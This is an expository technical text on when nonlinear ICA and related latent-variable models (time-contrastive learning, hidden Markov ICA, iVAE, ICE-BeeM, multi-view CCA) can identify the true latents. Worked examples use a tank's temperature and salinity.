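The score has one term per latent because the latents are independent of one another. Each term measures how much more often two values of a latent occur in succession than they would by chance.

A latent's past helps less with identification when its dynamics are Gaussian. Suppose each latent follows sₜ = ρsₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where eₜ is Gaussian noise. Given the previous state, the latent is Gaussian with mean ρsₜ₋₁ and constant variance. The past therefore changes only the means, so the latents may be identified only up to a linear mixture, as when the hour affects only the means.

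Covariances across time can remove this mixture if the latents have different values of ρ. Take ρ = 0.9 for temperature and 0.5 for salinity, both with unit variance. A 45-degree rotation gives outputs that are uncorrelated at any single moment, but the covariance between the current value of one and the previous value of the other has magnitude 0.2. This covariance should be zero under the model, so the analyst can reject the rotation. If both latents have the same ρ, the covariance is zero after every rotation. Nothing else in the data can help, because means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian process.

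If the noise is non-Gaussian, the analyst can separate two latents even when they have the same ρ and the same distribution. Rotating the latents also rotates the noise terms eₜ, and as in linear ICA, a rotation that mixes independent non-Gaussian variables makes them dependent.

It isn't enough, however, for the latents just to look non-Gaussian. In *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021) state the condition in terms of a mixed second derivative. When the theorem uses only two time points, the case to exclude is

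∂² log p(sₜ, sₜ₋₁) / ∂sₜ ∂sₜ₋₁ = c α(sₜ) α(sₜ₋₁)

for some constant c and function α. The left side is constant for a Gaussian process. If one distorts such a process with an increasing function, α is no longer constant, but f could contain the same distortion, so the rotation problem remains. At most one latent may have this form in any region of the latent space, and the derivative must not vanish throughout any region for any latent. Under these conditions, recovery is component-wise. The 2017 paper did not apply its version of the condition to every region separately, and Hälvä and colleagues believe that this was not quite sufficient to prove its theorem.

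### Segments that nobody observed

Time-contrastive learning leaves the choice of segments to the analyst. If a thermostat switches the tank's heater on and off at unknown times, segments of equal length will straddle the switches and give the same conditions many different labels. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä and Hyvärinen, 2020) instead treats the conditions as a hidden state. The next state depends only on the current one, through a transition matrix, and given the state, the latents are independent and have exponential-family distributions.

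Given the state at 12:00, the readings at 11:59, 12:00 and 12:01 are independent, so the proof can treat them as three views of a hidden class, an idea familiar from contamination tests. A theorem by Gassiat and colleagues shows that the distribution of three successive readings determines the transition probabilities and each state's distribution of readings, up to the labels of the states. The analyst can then compare states as if she had observed them and recover the same functions of the latents as with known segments, again up to an affine map.

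The theorem requires a known number of states. The states must be as numerous and as varied as the hours in the theorem for conditionally exponential latents. The distributions of readings in different states must be linearly independent, and every state must be reachable from every other. The transition matrix must have full rank. With two states, it lacks full rank exactly when the current state does not affect the probabilities of the next. Successive readings would then be independent draws from a mixture, which cannot identify the latents if f is arbitrary.

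For an observer who does not know the state, the probabilities of the different conditions may be the same at every minute, so the series can be stationary even though the variances keep changing. The changes then appear as dependence over time, with large deviations tending to follow large ones even if the values themselves are uncorrelated.

Hälvä and Hyvärinen simulated data with five latent variables and 11 hidden states over 100,000 time steps. Their method recovered the latent variables better than time-contrastive learning at every level of nonlinearity. The chance of leaving a state was 1 per cent per step, so a state lasted 100 steps on average. For time-contrastive learning, they split the data into 500-step segments, the best length they tried. Their method also identified the hidden state correctly about 80 per cent of the time with a two-layer mixing network and 68 per cent with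 a four-layer one. The comparison favoured their method because the data came from exactly the model it assumed and they gave it the correct number of states.

### Noise in the instruments

The theorems above need noiseless readings. Hälvä and colleagues allow

xₜ = f(sₜ) + εₜ

where the noise εₜ can have any unknown distribution. It may be correlated between instruments, and its variance may even be infinite. It must be independent of the latents, however, and a fresh draw each time. Memory is what makes this possible. An error at noon carries no information about the error a minute later, so anything that successive readings have in common must come from the latents.

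Their proof first recovers the distribution of the noiseless readings up to a constant shift, then uses the condition on mixed derivatives to find the inverse of f. The first step requires that the noiseless readings have no Gaussian part in any direction, because the analyst might otherwise mistake it for noise. It also requires the probability of a value beyond r to fall at least as fast as exp(−Br^a) for some B > 0 and a > 3/2. Gaussian tails satisfy this with a = 2, but Laplace tails, with a = 1, do not. Both requirements hold if f has a bounded range, as it would for instruments with a limited scale.

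In simulations from 2021 with series of 100,000 points, Hälvä and colleagues' model recovered the latents better than three alternatives, one of which was given the true hidden states. Two of the alternatives removed noise well without recovering the latents, so clean output is weak evidence of identification. On MEG data, a classifier using features learned from resting recordings distinguished sounds from images in volunteers it had not been trained on, and was more accurate than with features from two earlier methods. Hälvä and colleagues acknowledge that their fitting procedure is not guaranteed to find the right answer even with unlimited data, and that it is hard to say whether real latents are as independent as the theory assumes.

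### Sparse transitions in natural video

Klindt and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, derive a useful form of non-Gaussian memory from video. They measured how objects in segmented films move and change size between frames, and found that most changes are small but a few are large. Their model gives the transition from one frame to the next the log density

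log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) = −λ Σᵢ |sᵢ,ₜ − sᵢ,ₜ₋₁|^α + constant, with α < 2

Two models with the same λ and α can fit the data equally well only if they give the same sum for every pair of frames. With α = 2, the sum is the squared distance between the two states, which any rotation preserves. With α = 1, it is the sum of the absolute changes in each latent, which a rotation can alter. If only the first latent changes, by 1, the sum is 1, but after a rotation of 45 degrees both outputs change by 0.71 and the sum is 1.41. Only swapping latents, flipping their signs and shifting them by constants preserve the sum for every pair. This guarantee is stronger than component-wise recovery, and fixing the range of the latents can also rule out the shifts. The guarantee depends on the assumed shape of the transitions, because a model with a free choice of distribution could compensate for a distortion of each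 latent. The observations may also have more dimensions than the latents, as Hälvä and colleagues note.

To test the model on natural motion, Klindt and colleagues built a data set called KITTI Masks from street scenes filmed by a moving car. Each frame shows only the outline of a pedestrian. The outline's horizontal position, vertical position and size serve as the true latents, so one can compute MCC. The task is still much easier than learning from the original film, because the pedestrian is already separated from the background. The three latents may also be dependent. For example, a pedestrian who comes closer to the camera looks larger and appears at a different height in the frame.

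### Latents that influence one another

The models above treat each latent as a separate process, or let a shared hidden state drive them all. In the tank, however, a high temperature may raise the salinity a minute later by speeding up evaporation. Researchers have extended the theory to latents that influence one another over time, for instance by assuming that each influences only a few others. *Where Latents Belong and How They Flow* (Li, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) cites work from 2025 that uses this sparsity assumption, and other work in which the set of active latents varies over time.

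The paper's own theorem concerns the role of each latent, meaning which groups of observed variables it affects, whether earlier latents influence it, and whether it influences later ones. The main tool is again a matrix of mixed second derivatives, this time of log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ). Its entry in row j and column i is nonzero somewhere if and only if latent i influences latent j at the next step. For any fixed current state, the matrices for all possible next states must span every pattern that the links allow, and a similar condition applies with the next state fixed. The learned model must also not contain more connections to the observed groups, or more latents that send or receive influence, than the true one. Under these conditions, a single relabelling of the latents matches all their roles in the learned model to those in the true one.

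Linear dynamics with Gaussian noise are a problem here too, because the matrix of derivatives is then constant. It spans only one dimension, so the condition fails as soon as there are two links. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem does not guarantee that the latents' values can be recovered, because two latents with the same role may still be mixed with each other. Li and colleagues test their method on simulated data and then apply it to meetings with several participants, where the true roles are unknown.

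### Stationary latents without memory

Suppose now that temperature and salinity are fresh draws from the same distribution every minute. The readings still come in order, but the order carries no information, and every method above loses the quantity it relies on:

| Method | What it uses | Its value for these latents |
|---|---|---|
| Time-contrastive learning | Differences λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1) between segments | All zero |
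| Slow feature analysis | Differences in speed between signals | All zero |
| Permutation-contrastive learning | Log ratio of true to shuffled pairs | Zero for every pair |
| Hidden Markov nonlinear ICA | Rank of the transition matrix | 1, if the states are drawn afresh each minute |

If the series has no memory, the problem is again that of independent samples, and Darmois's construction applies. Slow feature analysis still returns an answer, because some signals in a finite sample look slower than others by chance, but that answer is what Sprekeler and colleagues call a random mixture. One way to detect this is to shuffle the series in time and run the method again. If the slowest signal from the original series is no slower than the slowest signals from shuffled copies, the test gives no evidence of memory.

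A series with memory can also become memoryless if the readings are too far apart. If the temperature's correlation with its past halves every hour, it is 0.89 after ten minutes but less than one ten-millionth after a day. Daily readings would then be useless for these methods, however many years they covered. Very frequent readings can be wasteful too, because neighbouring ones are nearly identical. For a fixed number of samples, Sprekeler and colleagues recommend an intermediate sampling rate.

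The latents can still be identified when only one of them lacks memory. If that one is the salinity, slow feature analysis can still find the temperature up to a monotonic function. The analyst can then use Darmois's recipe with the estimated temperature in place of the first reading. Among moments with the same temperature, the percentile of the speed of sound is also the percentile of the salinity, provided that sound always travels faster in saltier water. The recipe gives the right answer because its first variable is a true latent. If two latents lacked memory, the percentile-and-rotation maps would again leave that pair undetermined.

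## Generative models with a prior that depends on the auxiliary variable

The classifiers described above learn an encoder but no model of how the latents produce the readings. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns both. Its decoder gives a distribution over readings for each latent state, and its encoder gives a distribution q(s | x) over the states that could have produced a reading. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the observed readings, but computing it means averaging over every possible latent state, which is usually intractable. A VAE therefore maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability.

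If the prior p(s) is the same for every observation, even a perfect fit to the data leaves the latents undetermined, because the decoder can compensate for any map of the latents that preserves the prior. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* therefore replaces p(s) with a prior p(s | u) that depends on the auxiliary variable u. The resulting model is the identifiable VAE (iVAE).

### The model and its training bound

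iVAE assumes that x = f(s) + ε, where f is injective, so two different states never give the same noiseless readings. There may be more instruments than latents. The noise ε is independent of the latents, and the analyst must know its distribution, because the theorem compares only models with the same noise. Given u, the latents are independent and conditionally exponential of order k, with functions Tᵢⱼ(sᵢ) and numbers λᵢⱼ(u) as before. For the tank, the prior could be a Gaussian whose means and variances a network computes from the hour.

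The encoder also receives u, and the bound for one reading is

log p(x | u) ≥ E[log p(x | s)] − KL(q(s | x, u) ‖ p(s | u))

Here E averages over states drawn from q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The first term is higher when the decoder can reconstruct the reading from those states. The second penalises an encoder whose distribution is far from the prior for that hour. The two sides are equal when q is the true posterior p(s | x, u), the distribution of the latents given both the reading and the hour.

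### Removing the noise

Suppose two versions of the model give the same distribution of readings at every u. The first step of the proof is to show that they also agree about the noiseless readings f(s). At any given hour, noise blurs the density of f(s), an operation called convolution. A Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication:

F[x | u](ω) = F[f(s) | u](ω) φ(ω)

F denotes the Fourier transform of a density at frequency ω, and φ is the transform of the noise density, known as its characteristic function. Both versions have the same left side and the same φ, so dividing by φ shows that their noiseless readings also have the same distribution.

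This works only if the noise's characteristic function φ is nonzero almost everywhere. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ qualifies, since φ(ω) = exp(−σ²ω²/2) is never zero. Noise with a density proportional to (sin x / x)² does not, because its characteristic function is zero above a certain frequency, and detail above that frequency can't be recovered from any amount of data.

With finite data, Gaussian noise can be nearly as harmful. If σ = 0.1, then φ(30) is 0.011, and dividing by it multiplies any sampling error by 90. Ripples in the density at this frequency are 0.21 apart, only about twice the standard deviation of the noise. As with noisy linear mixing, even perfect deconvolution would not reveal the tank's exact state at any one moment.

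### Comparing values of u

Let s and s̃ be the latents that the two versions assign to the same noiseless reading. The next step is to take the log density at some hour u_l and subtract the log density at u₀. The Jacobian terms do not depend on the hour, so they cancel, as they did for the classifier. This leaves

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ(sᵢ)[λᵢⱼ(u_l) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)] = Σᵢⱼ T̃ᵢⱼ(s̃ᵢ)[λ̃ᵢⱼ(u_l) − λ̃ᵢⱼ(u₀)] + constant

With n latents there are nk functions on the left, so one needs the same nk + 1 values of u as for the classifier. Let L be the matrix of the differences in λᵢⱼ, with a row for each hour after the first, and let L̃ be its counterpart in the other version. If L is invertible,

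T(s) = A T̃(s̃) + c, with A = L⁻¹L̃

where T(s) lists all the Tᵢⱼ(sᵢ). The matrix A must be invertible as well. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the functions in T(s) would be constant, which the theorem excludes by assuming that the functions for each latent are linearly independent on every set of positive measure. So L̃ is also invertible. If the λ̃ᵢⱼ in a fitted model don't vary enough for this, either the true ones don't either or the fit is not exact.

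### From a linear mixture to separate latents

A further theorem shows that A cannot mix different latents if k is at least 2, the Tᵢⱼ are twice differentiable, and f has all its second-order cross derivatives. For example, if the latents are Gaussian and their means and variances both change, the functions for temperature are s₁ and s₁². By the last equation, each is a function of s̃₁ plus a function of s̃₂. If s₁ were equal to s̃₁ + s̃₂, then s₁² would contain the term 2s̃₁s̃₂, which cannot be split into a function of s̃₁ plus a function of s̃₂.

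To cover nonlinear relations as well, take the mixed second derivative of T(s₁) with respect to s̃₁ and s̃₂, which must be zero for both functions:

T″(s₁)(∂₁s₁)(∂₂s₁) + T′(s₁)∂₁∂₂s₁ = 0

With T(s₁) = s₁, this gives ∂₁∂₂s₁ = 0. With T(s₁) = s₁², it then gives (∂₁s₁)(∂₂s₁) = 0, so the temperature depends on at most one of the estimated latents. The ambiguity is therefore component-wise.

When k = 1, each latent has only one function, and the argument depends on that function's shape. Suppose only the variances change, so that s₁² = as̃₁² + bs̃₂² + c. The states with average temperature, s₁ = 0, form a curve, and at every point on it the slope of s₁² is zero in every direction. If a and b were both nonzero, the right side would have zero slope only at the single point s̃₁ = s̃₂ = 0. So one of them must be zero, and the squares are not mixed. The general theorem requires each function to be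 non-monotonic and f to have continuous partial derivatives. It does not cover Gaussian latents whose means alone change, because the slope of T(s₁) = s₁ is never zero, and for these latents the rotation remains.

The theory does not cover discrete observations, such as those from an instrument that reports only "high" or "low", because a few discrete values cannot distinguish a continuum of states. The published paper claimed that it did, but the authors later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. In their simulations with 100 binary observations and ten latents, iVAE still recovered the latents better than an ordinary VAE.

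### What training has to achieve

These theorems concern models that fit perfectly. The paper also proves that, with unlimited data, training finds such a model if it reaches the global maximum of the bound and q can represent the true posterior exactly.

The last condition did not hold in the paper's experiments, where q was a Gaussian that treated the latents as independent. Suppose the readings are x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂, each with the same small amount of Gaussian noise. If the analyst overestimates the salinity, she must underestimate the temperature to match x₁. Their correlation in the true posterior is therefore −0.71, which q cannot represent. The bound at the true parameters is 0.35 below the log-likelihood for every reading, however much data there is and however small the noise. A decoder in which the latents move the readings in perpendicular directions has almost no such gap,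 so it could have a higher bound than the true decoder despite fitting the readings less well.

The global maximum is also hard to guarantee, since gradient training can stop at a local one.

### Comparisons with ordinary autoencoders

The simulations in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020) used five observed variables and 40 segments of 1,000 samples, with the segment number as u. The latents were zero-mean Gaussians whose variances changed between segments. With five latents, iVAE achieved an MCC above 0.95. An ordinary VAE with the same architecture apart from the prior failed to recover the latents, as did β-VAE and β-TC-VAE, two variants designed for disentanglement. iVAE's advantage over all three was larger with more latents.

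This is good evidence that the conditional prior matters, although the data came from the model that iVAE assumes. The scores are also easy to interpret because the latents' means were all zero. The segment number therefore does not help predict a latent's value, and an encoder that ignored the readings would have an MCC near zero. If a latent had variance 1 and a mean of 1 by day and −1 by night, an encoder could ignore the reading, output the mean for the hour, and still get a correlation of 0.71. For such data, one should compare MCC with the score of the prior means alone.

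The bound can also help with choices that a classifier's accuracy does not determine. In one simulation with 80 observed variables and 15 true latents, the bound improved much more slowly once the model had about 15 latents. In another, models with a higher bound tended to recover the latents better.

### Encoders that ignore the readings

Kim, Liu and Wei (2022), in *Covariate-informed Representation Learning to Prevent Posterior Collapse of iVAE*, found that training can end with an encoder whose output depends only on u. They call this posterior collapse and define it as q(s | x, u) = p(s | u) for every sample, which makes the KL term in the bound zero.

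A high noise variance in the model favors collapsed solutions. Suppose a single instrument's readings have a variance of 0.4 within each hour, but the analyst sets the noise variance to 0.5. The assumed noise then exceeds the variation within an hour, and a model with a linear decoder can do no better than to give every reading from that hour the same latent value. Kim and colleagues prove that, under two conditions on the reconstruction error, some collapsed solution has a better bound than any given iVAE once the noise variance is large enough.

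One proposed modification of iVAE mixes q(s | x, u) with a second distribution, q(s | x), in whatever proportion gives the tightest bound for each sample. Because q(s | x) does not depend on u, it cannot match a prior that changes with u. The table shows the MCC of both methods on three simulated data sets, averaged over 20 runs.

| Shape of the latents' distribution | iVAE, using x and u | iVAE, using x only | Modified, using x and u | Modified, using x only |
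|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Quadratic | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Two circles | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In the last two data sets, iVAE's estimates were much worse when computed from both u and the readings than from the readings alone. More information should not make estimates worse, so this suggests that q relied too heavily on the prior.

The posterior also collapsed on brain scans from a large study of adolescents, where u consisted of age, sex, puberty level and a behaviour score. A classifier predicting sex had an error rate of 48 per cent with iVAE's features, 37 per cent with a plain autoencoder's features, about 10 per cent with the raw measurements and 9 per cent with the modified method's features. These error rates measure how much information the features retained, not whether they were the true latents.

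Kim and colleagues tested iVAE as a rival to their own method, and their version differed from the one used in the 2020 experiments. They set q proportional to the prior times a factor computed from x. This makes collapse easy, because q equals the prior whenever that factor is flat. Their results therefore show that iVAE can fail badly, but not how often the original version does.

*Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (Clapham et al., 2026) cites a proof that identifiable VAEs cannot collapse. This does not rule out collapse in an iVAE, because the iVAE theorem uses "identifiable" in a different sense. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that collapse occurs if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable. Kim and colleagues explain that a latent variable is identifiable in this sense if the data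 can distinguish its values when the parameters are fixed. The iVAE theorem is about whether the data determine the parameters. It does not force a decoder network to be injective during training, and the approximate posterior q can match the prior even when the true posterior does not.

### Latents that remain dependent given u

iVAE also relies on the latents being independent at each value of u. *ICE-BeeM* drops this assumption. Its model has no explicit latents, only two networks, h for the readings and g for the auxiliary variable:

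p(x | u) = exp(−h(x) · g(u)) / Z(u)

The dot product is called the energy, and readings with low energy are more likely. Z(u) makes the density integrate to one. If two versions of the model give the same densities, subtracting the log densities at u₀ from the log densities at other values of u again gives linear equations. With n features and n + 1 values of u at which g varies in n independent directions, h is unique up to an affine map. Under some further conditions, requiring the features to be non-negative or adding their squares to the energy can leave only their order, scale and shift undetermined.

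This shows that different training runs should learn the same features, but not that those features are the latents. For that, the paper assumes

p(s | u) = μ(s) exp[Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ(sᵢ)λᵢⱼ(u)] / Γ(u)

where Γ(u) normalises the density and μ can be any joint function of the latents, so they need not be independent given u. Since μ does not depend on u, it cancels in the log differences, just as the Jacobian does. The rest of the proof resembles the one for iVAE, and recovery is component-wise under similar conditions on the Tᵢⱼ and the number of values of u.

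The auxiliary variable must still act on each latent separately. Suppose the joint log density of temperature s₁ and salinity s₂ is −½(p₁s₁² + p₂s₂²) + s₁s₂/2 plus a term that doesn't depend on s₁ or s₂, where p₁ and p₂ depend on the hour. Their correlation is 0.5 when p₁ = p₂ = 1, and falls to 0.25 when p₁ rises to 4 and p₂ stays at 1. The model allows this change in correlation because the coefficient of s₁s₂ is the same at every hour.

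It does not cover the evaporating tank, where the salinity is half the temperature plus an independent quantity e. If e has variance v(u), the coefficient of s₁s₂ is 1/(2v(u)), which changes with that variance. Like the classifier, the energy-based model would return temperature and e instead of temperature and salinity.

The extra generality has drawbacks. The theorem linking the features to the latents assumes noiseless readings. There is no decoder, so the analyst cannot simulate how the readings would change if the temperature rose. Z(u) is also intractable, which rules out ordinary maximum likelihood. *ICE-BeeM* instead uses denoising score matching, which fits the slope of the log density, and flow-contrastive estimation, which trains the model to distinguish real readings from artificial ones. With enough features, the model can approximate any positive conditional density on a bounded,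 closed range. But this may take more features than there are readings, in which case only the affine guarantee applies.

In the 2020 paper's simulations with five latents and eight segments, the energy-based model did about as well as iVAE and time-contrastive learning when the latents were independent given u. It did better than both when the latents were dependent given u, particularly with a four-layer mixing network. All three methods became less accurate as the mixing network got deeper.

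The paper also trained the model on photographs and handwritten digits, with the class label as u, and compared it with an energy-based model that did not use labels. Across 20 random starting points, features learned with labels agreed better between runs. In another test, a classifier used features learned from eight classes to tell apart two new ones. On images of clothing, one network was 77 per cent accurate with labels and 56 per cent without. The paper attributes this gain to identifiability, but with the most elaborate network, accuracy was 99.7 per cent with labels and 99.9 per cent without.

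## Two or more noisy views of the same latents

The auxiliary variable can also be a second view. Suppose the analyst hangs a second pair of instruments at the other end of the tank, where the water is often slightly warmer or saltier. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* proves that two such views can identify the latents even if each has its own arbitrary smooth and invertible mixing function. The result holds even if the temperature and salinity are drawn each minute from the same distribution, independently of earlier values, a case in which every method based on time fails. The analyst only needs to know which readings were taken at the same moment.

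### One clean view and one corrupted view

In the simplest setting, the first view is free of noise. Let x₁ and x₂ now each stand for a whole view, that is, a pair of readings:

x₁ = f₁(s) and x₂ = f₂(z), with zᵢ = gᵢ(sᵢ, nᵢ)

The latents s are independent of one another, and the noise terms nᵢ are independent of one another and of the latents. Each corrupted latent zᵢ depends only on one true latent and its own noise. For example, the temperature at the second probe may differ from that at the first, but the difference cannot depend on the salinity. The functions f₁ and f₂ can be completely different, so the second probe could measure density and refractive index instead.

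To learn the encoder, the analyst shuffles the second probe's readings in time and trains a classifier to distinguish true pairs (x₁, x₂) from mismatched ones. The classifier's score has the same form as before, with the second view in place of the hour:

r(x₁, x₂) = ψ₁(h₁(x₁), x₂) + ψ₂(h₂(x₁), x₂)

The Jacobian of f₂ cancels from the log density ratio, and the optimal score is

log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₂) = Σᵢ [log p(zᵢ | sᵢ) − log p(zᵢ)]

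This has one term per latent, so the classifier can represent it when h is the inverse of f₁. If the views also satisfy a condition described below, then by the theorem, with infinite data, each output of h is an invertible function of a different latent.

Permutation-contrastive learning has the same optimal score, with the previous reading as the second view. It requires the same mixing function at both times, whereas here the two views can have different mixing functions.

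### Why the noise is necessary

If both probes measured exactly the same water, x₂ would be a function of x₁. True pairs would then lie on a two-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional space of possible pairs, while mismatched pairs would fill the space. The density ratio would be infinite on the surface and zero elsewhere, so the classifier would have no finite score to learn.

Suppose the temperature is a standard Gaussian variable and the second probe adds Gaussian noise with variance v. Where both temperatures are exactly average, the density of true pairs is √((1 + v)/v) times the density of mismatched pairs. This ratio is about 10 for v = 0.01 and about 100 for v = 0.0001, and it grows without bound as v goes to zero.

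Without noise, replacing the classifier with another method would not help. One can apply a percentile-and-rotation map to the latents and change both f₁ and f₂ to compensate, leaving every pair of readings the same, so the second view rules out nothing. Noise helps because it acts on each latent separately. If only the temperature differs between the probes, a map that mixes the latents makes both of its outputs differ, and they no longer fit the model.

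### Sufficiently distinct views

The noise must also have enough variety. Let αᵢ(sᵢ, zᵢ) = log p(zᵢ | sᵢ), and write αᵢ′ and αᵢ″ for its first and second derivatives with respect to sᵢ. For d latents, define

w(s, z) = (α₁′, …, α_d′, α₁″, …, α_d″)

The views are sufficiently distinct if, for every s, there are 2d values of z for which the vectors w(s, z) are linearly independent. (The formal definition in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* differentiates with respect to zᵢ instead, but its proof uses derivatives with respect to sᵢ.)

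The proof uses the same mixed second derivatives as the proof for auxiliary variables. Two latents require four values rather than five, because log p(x₂) does not depend on x₁ and so adds no unknown to the equations. The condition does not involve the distribution of the latents, so they may all be Gaussian.

Suppose each corrupted latent is the true latent plus noise, zᵢ = sᵢ + nᵢ. The table compares standard Gaussian noise with standard logistic noise, whose distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails.

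| Errors in temperature and salinity | w for Gaussian errors | w for logistic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −0.50, −0.50) |
| 2, 0 | (2, 0, −1, −1) | (0.76, 0, −0.21, −0.50) |
| −2, 0 | (−2, 0, −1, −1) | (−0.76, 0, −0.21, −0.50) |
| 0, 2 | (0, 2, −1, −1) | (0, 0.76, −0.50, −0.21) |

The four logistic vectors are linearly independent. The Gaussian vectors are linearly dependent because the second and third add up to twice the first, and they would remain dependent under any other choice of errors.

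More generally, additive errors with smooth, positive densities violate the condition only if, for at least two latents, some weighted sum of αᵢ′ and αᵢ″ is constant across all values of the error. This happens only for Gaussian errors and for the family of logarithms of gamma-distributed variables. Gaussian errors in a single latent therefore don't violate the condition, much as linear ICA allows a single Gaussian latent.

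### Gaussian noise

Additive Gaussian noise is probably the first model that most analysts would try. If its variances are σ₁² and σ₂², then

w(s, z) = ((z₁ − s₁)/σ₁², (z₂ − s₂)/σ₂², −1/σ₁², −1/σ₂²)

The last two entries never change, so the vectors span only three of the four dimensions. With ten latents they would span 11 of 20. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee, but the earlier theorem for conditionally exponential latents does. By Bayes' rule,

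p(sᵢ | zᵢ) ∝ p(sᵢ) exp(−sᵢ²/2σᵢ²) exp(sᵢzᵢ/σᵢ²)

The corrupted latent zᵢ affects this density only through the coefficient of sᵢ. The latents are therefore conditionally exponential of order 1, with Tᵢ(sᵢ) = sᵢ, and one can recover them up to an affine map.

The optimal score leads to the same result. Pair one reading x₁ with two different readings from the second probe, whose corrupted latents are z and z*. The scores of the two pairs differ by

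s₁(z₁ − z₁*)/σ₁² + s₂(z₂ − z₂*)/σ₂² + constant

where the constant does not depend on x₁. A third reading from the second probe gives another such difference. The analyst does not know the coefficients, so she has two unknown linear combinations of temperature and salinity.

Since the latents are independent over the whole record, linear ICA can separate them if at most one is Gaussian. Only their order, signs, scales and shifts then remain unknown, which is a stronger result than component-wise recovery. The noise has the same spread at every temperature, so we can use it to check whether an output stretches one part of the range more than another.

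If both latents are Gaussian, only a difference between their canonical correlations can separate them, as with linear views.

### Two corrupted views

Usually neither view is clean. If the first view has independent noise of its own, the analyst can train an encoder for each view with the score

r(x₁, x₂) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(h₁ᵢ(x₁), h₂ᵢ(x₂))

where h₁ᵢ and h₂ᵢ are output i of the two encoders. If the views are sufficiently distinct in both directions, each encoder recovers its own view's corrupted latents up to a component-wise ambiguity. The outputs are also aligned, so if output 1 follows the temperature in one view, it does so in the other. Otherwise, no term in the score would depend on both estimates of the temperature, and the score could not reflect that the temperatures at the two probes are related. Two encoders trained separately, each with its own classifier, could return the latents in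 different orders.

Inverting the mixing function no longer recovers the true latents. If the noise has a quarter of the temperature's variance, even a perfect encoder's estimate has a correlation of 0.89 with the true temperature. A less noisy first probe would raise this limit, but more data would not. If the noise has one hundredth of the temperature's variance, the correlation is 0.995. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* proves that the error goes to zero as the noise in the first view does, up to an invertible function of each latent, if the effect of the noise is bounded and the corruption function is invertible when the noise is zero. The second view has to stay noisy for the density ratio to exist.

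This limit matters less if researchers also want to study the corruption, such as each viewer's own reaction in the film recordings. A researcher who wants only the shared response still has to combine the views.

### Infinitely many views

Averaging seems the obvious way to combine views, since independent errors cancel. But each view's estimate is in different unknown units. For a single latent s, the output for view k is

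yₖ = cₖ(s + nₖ)

where cₖ is an unknown invertible function and the noise is additive with mean zero. To collect these outputs, the analyst pairs view 1 with each of the other views in turn. Different pairs may return the latents in different orders, but every pair includes estimates from view 1. Two of these estimates are functions of each other if they follow the same latent and independent if they do not, so she can match them.

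She then looks for functions eₖ that would put all the outputs in the same units. Any choice gives an average of eₖ(yₖ) across views and a residual for each view. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* requires that the average converges, the variances are bounded, and the residuals have mean zero, are independent across views and do not depend on s. With infinitely many views, these conditions imply that

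eₖ(yₖ) = a(s + nₖ) + b

with the same a and b for every view. The average is then as + b, so the latent is free of noise and known up to one scale and one shift.

The requirement that the residuals do not depend on s excludes nonlinear choices such as eₖ(yₖ) = (s + nₖ)³. With standard Gaussian noise, the average over views is s³ + 3s, and the residual has a standard deviation of 3.9 when s = 0 but 17.4 when s = 2. The analyst cannot check this requirement directly because s is unknown. The paper conjectures that a condition she can test, independence of the residuals from the average, would be enough.

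This result requires the noise to be additive in the units in which we want to recover the latent. If the salinity at each probe differs from the average by a random percentage, the noise is additive in the logarithm of salinity, and the method would return the logarithm. The theorem also doesn't quantify the error for a finite number of views, such as ten or a hundred. The paper supports its results with mathematical proofs only and has no experiments in any of its three settings.

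### Shared and private variation

In the models above, every latent affects every view. Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA*, allow views that have only some latents in common:

xₖ = fₖ(Aₖs + nₖ)

The latents s are independent standard Gaussians, and the noise nₖ is standard Gaussian and private to view k. The matrix Aₖ can mix the latents or leave some of them out, and fₖ is smooth and invertible. This is Bach and Jordan's model with an unknown distortion applied to each view. Assuming that the noise has identity covariance is not restrictive, because fₖ can absorb any invertible linear map.

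Nonlinear CCA trains an encoder for each view, whitens the outputs, and maximises the sum of the canonical correlations over all pairs of views. If the encoders can be any functions, the distortions fₖ do not affect the maximum, for the same reason as in slow feature analysis.

For two views, a linear change of coordinates turns Aₖs + nₖ into matched pairs of variables (u₁, v₁), (u₂, v₂) and so on. The variables uⱼ and vⱼ have correlation tⱼ, and different pairs are independent of each other. A suitable polynomial of degree m in uⱼ has correlation tⱼᵐ with the same polynomial in vⱼ, and multiplying such polynomials in different variables multiplies their correlations.

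A nonlinear function of one shared variable can therefore be more correlated across the views than another shared variable is. A similar problem occurs with the latents in slow feature analysis. If t₁ = 0.9 and t₂ = 0.8, the quadratic function of u₁ has a correlation of 0.81, slightly higher than that of u₂, so an encoder with two outputs would return u₁ and its quadratic function instead of u₂. To exclude this, Han and colleagues assume that the smallest nonzero tⱼ is greater than the square of the largest. With enough outputs, the encoders then recover the shared directions of each view up to a rotation.

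Without this assumption, they prove only that some linear combinations of infinitely many outputs give the shared directions. An analyst would still have to find those combinations. Even under the assumption, the method removes only noise perpendicular to the shared directions, so noise along those directions still corrupts the estimate.

A third view can help isolate the latents that all the views share. Suppose the temperature affects all three probes, one current affects only probes 1 and 2, and another affects only probes 1 and 3. Probe 1 then shares the temperature and the first current with probe 2, and the temperature and the second current with probe 3. Only one direction is common to both comparisons, and it gives the best estimate of the temperature from probe 1, up to sign and scale. If several latents affect all the views, they remain mixed by a rotation.

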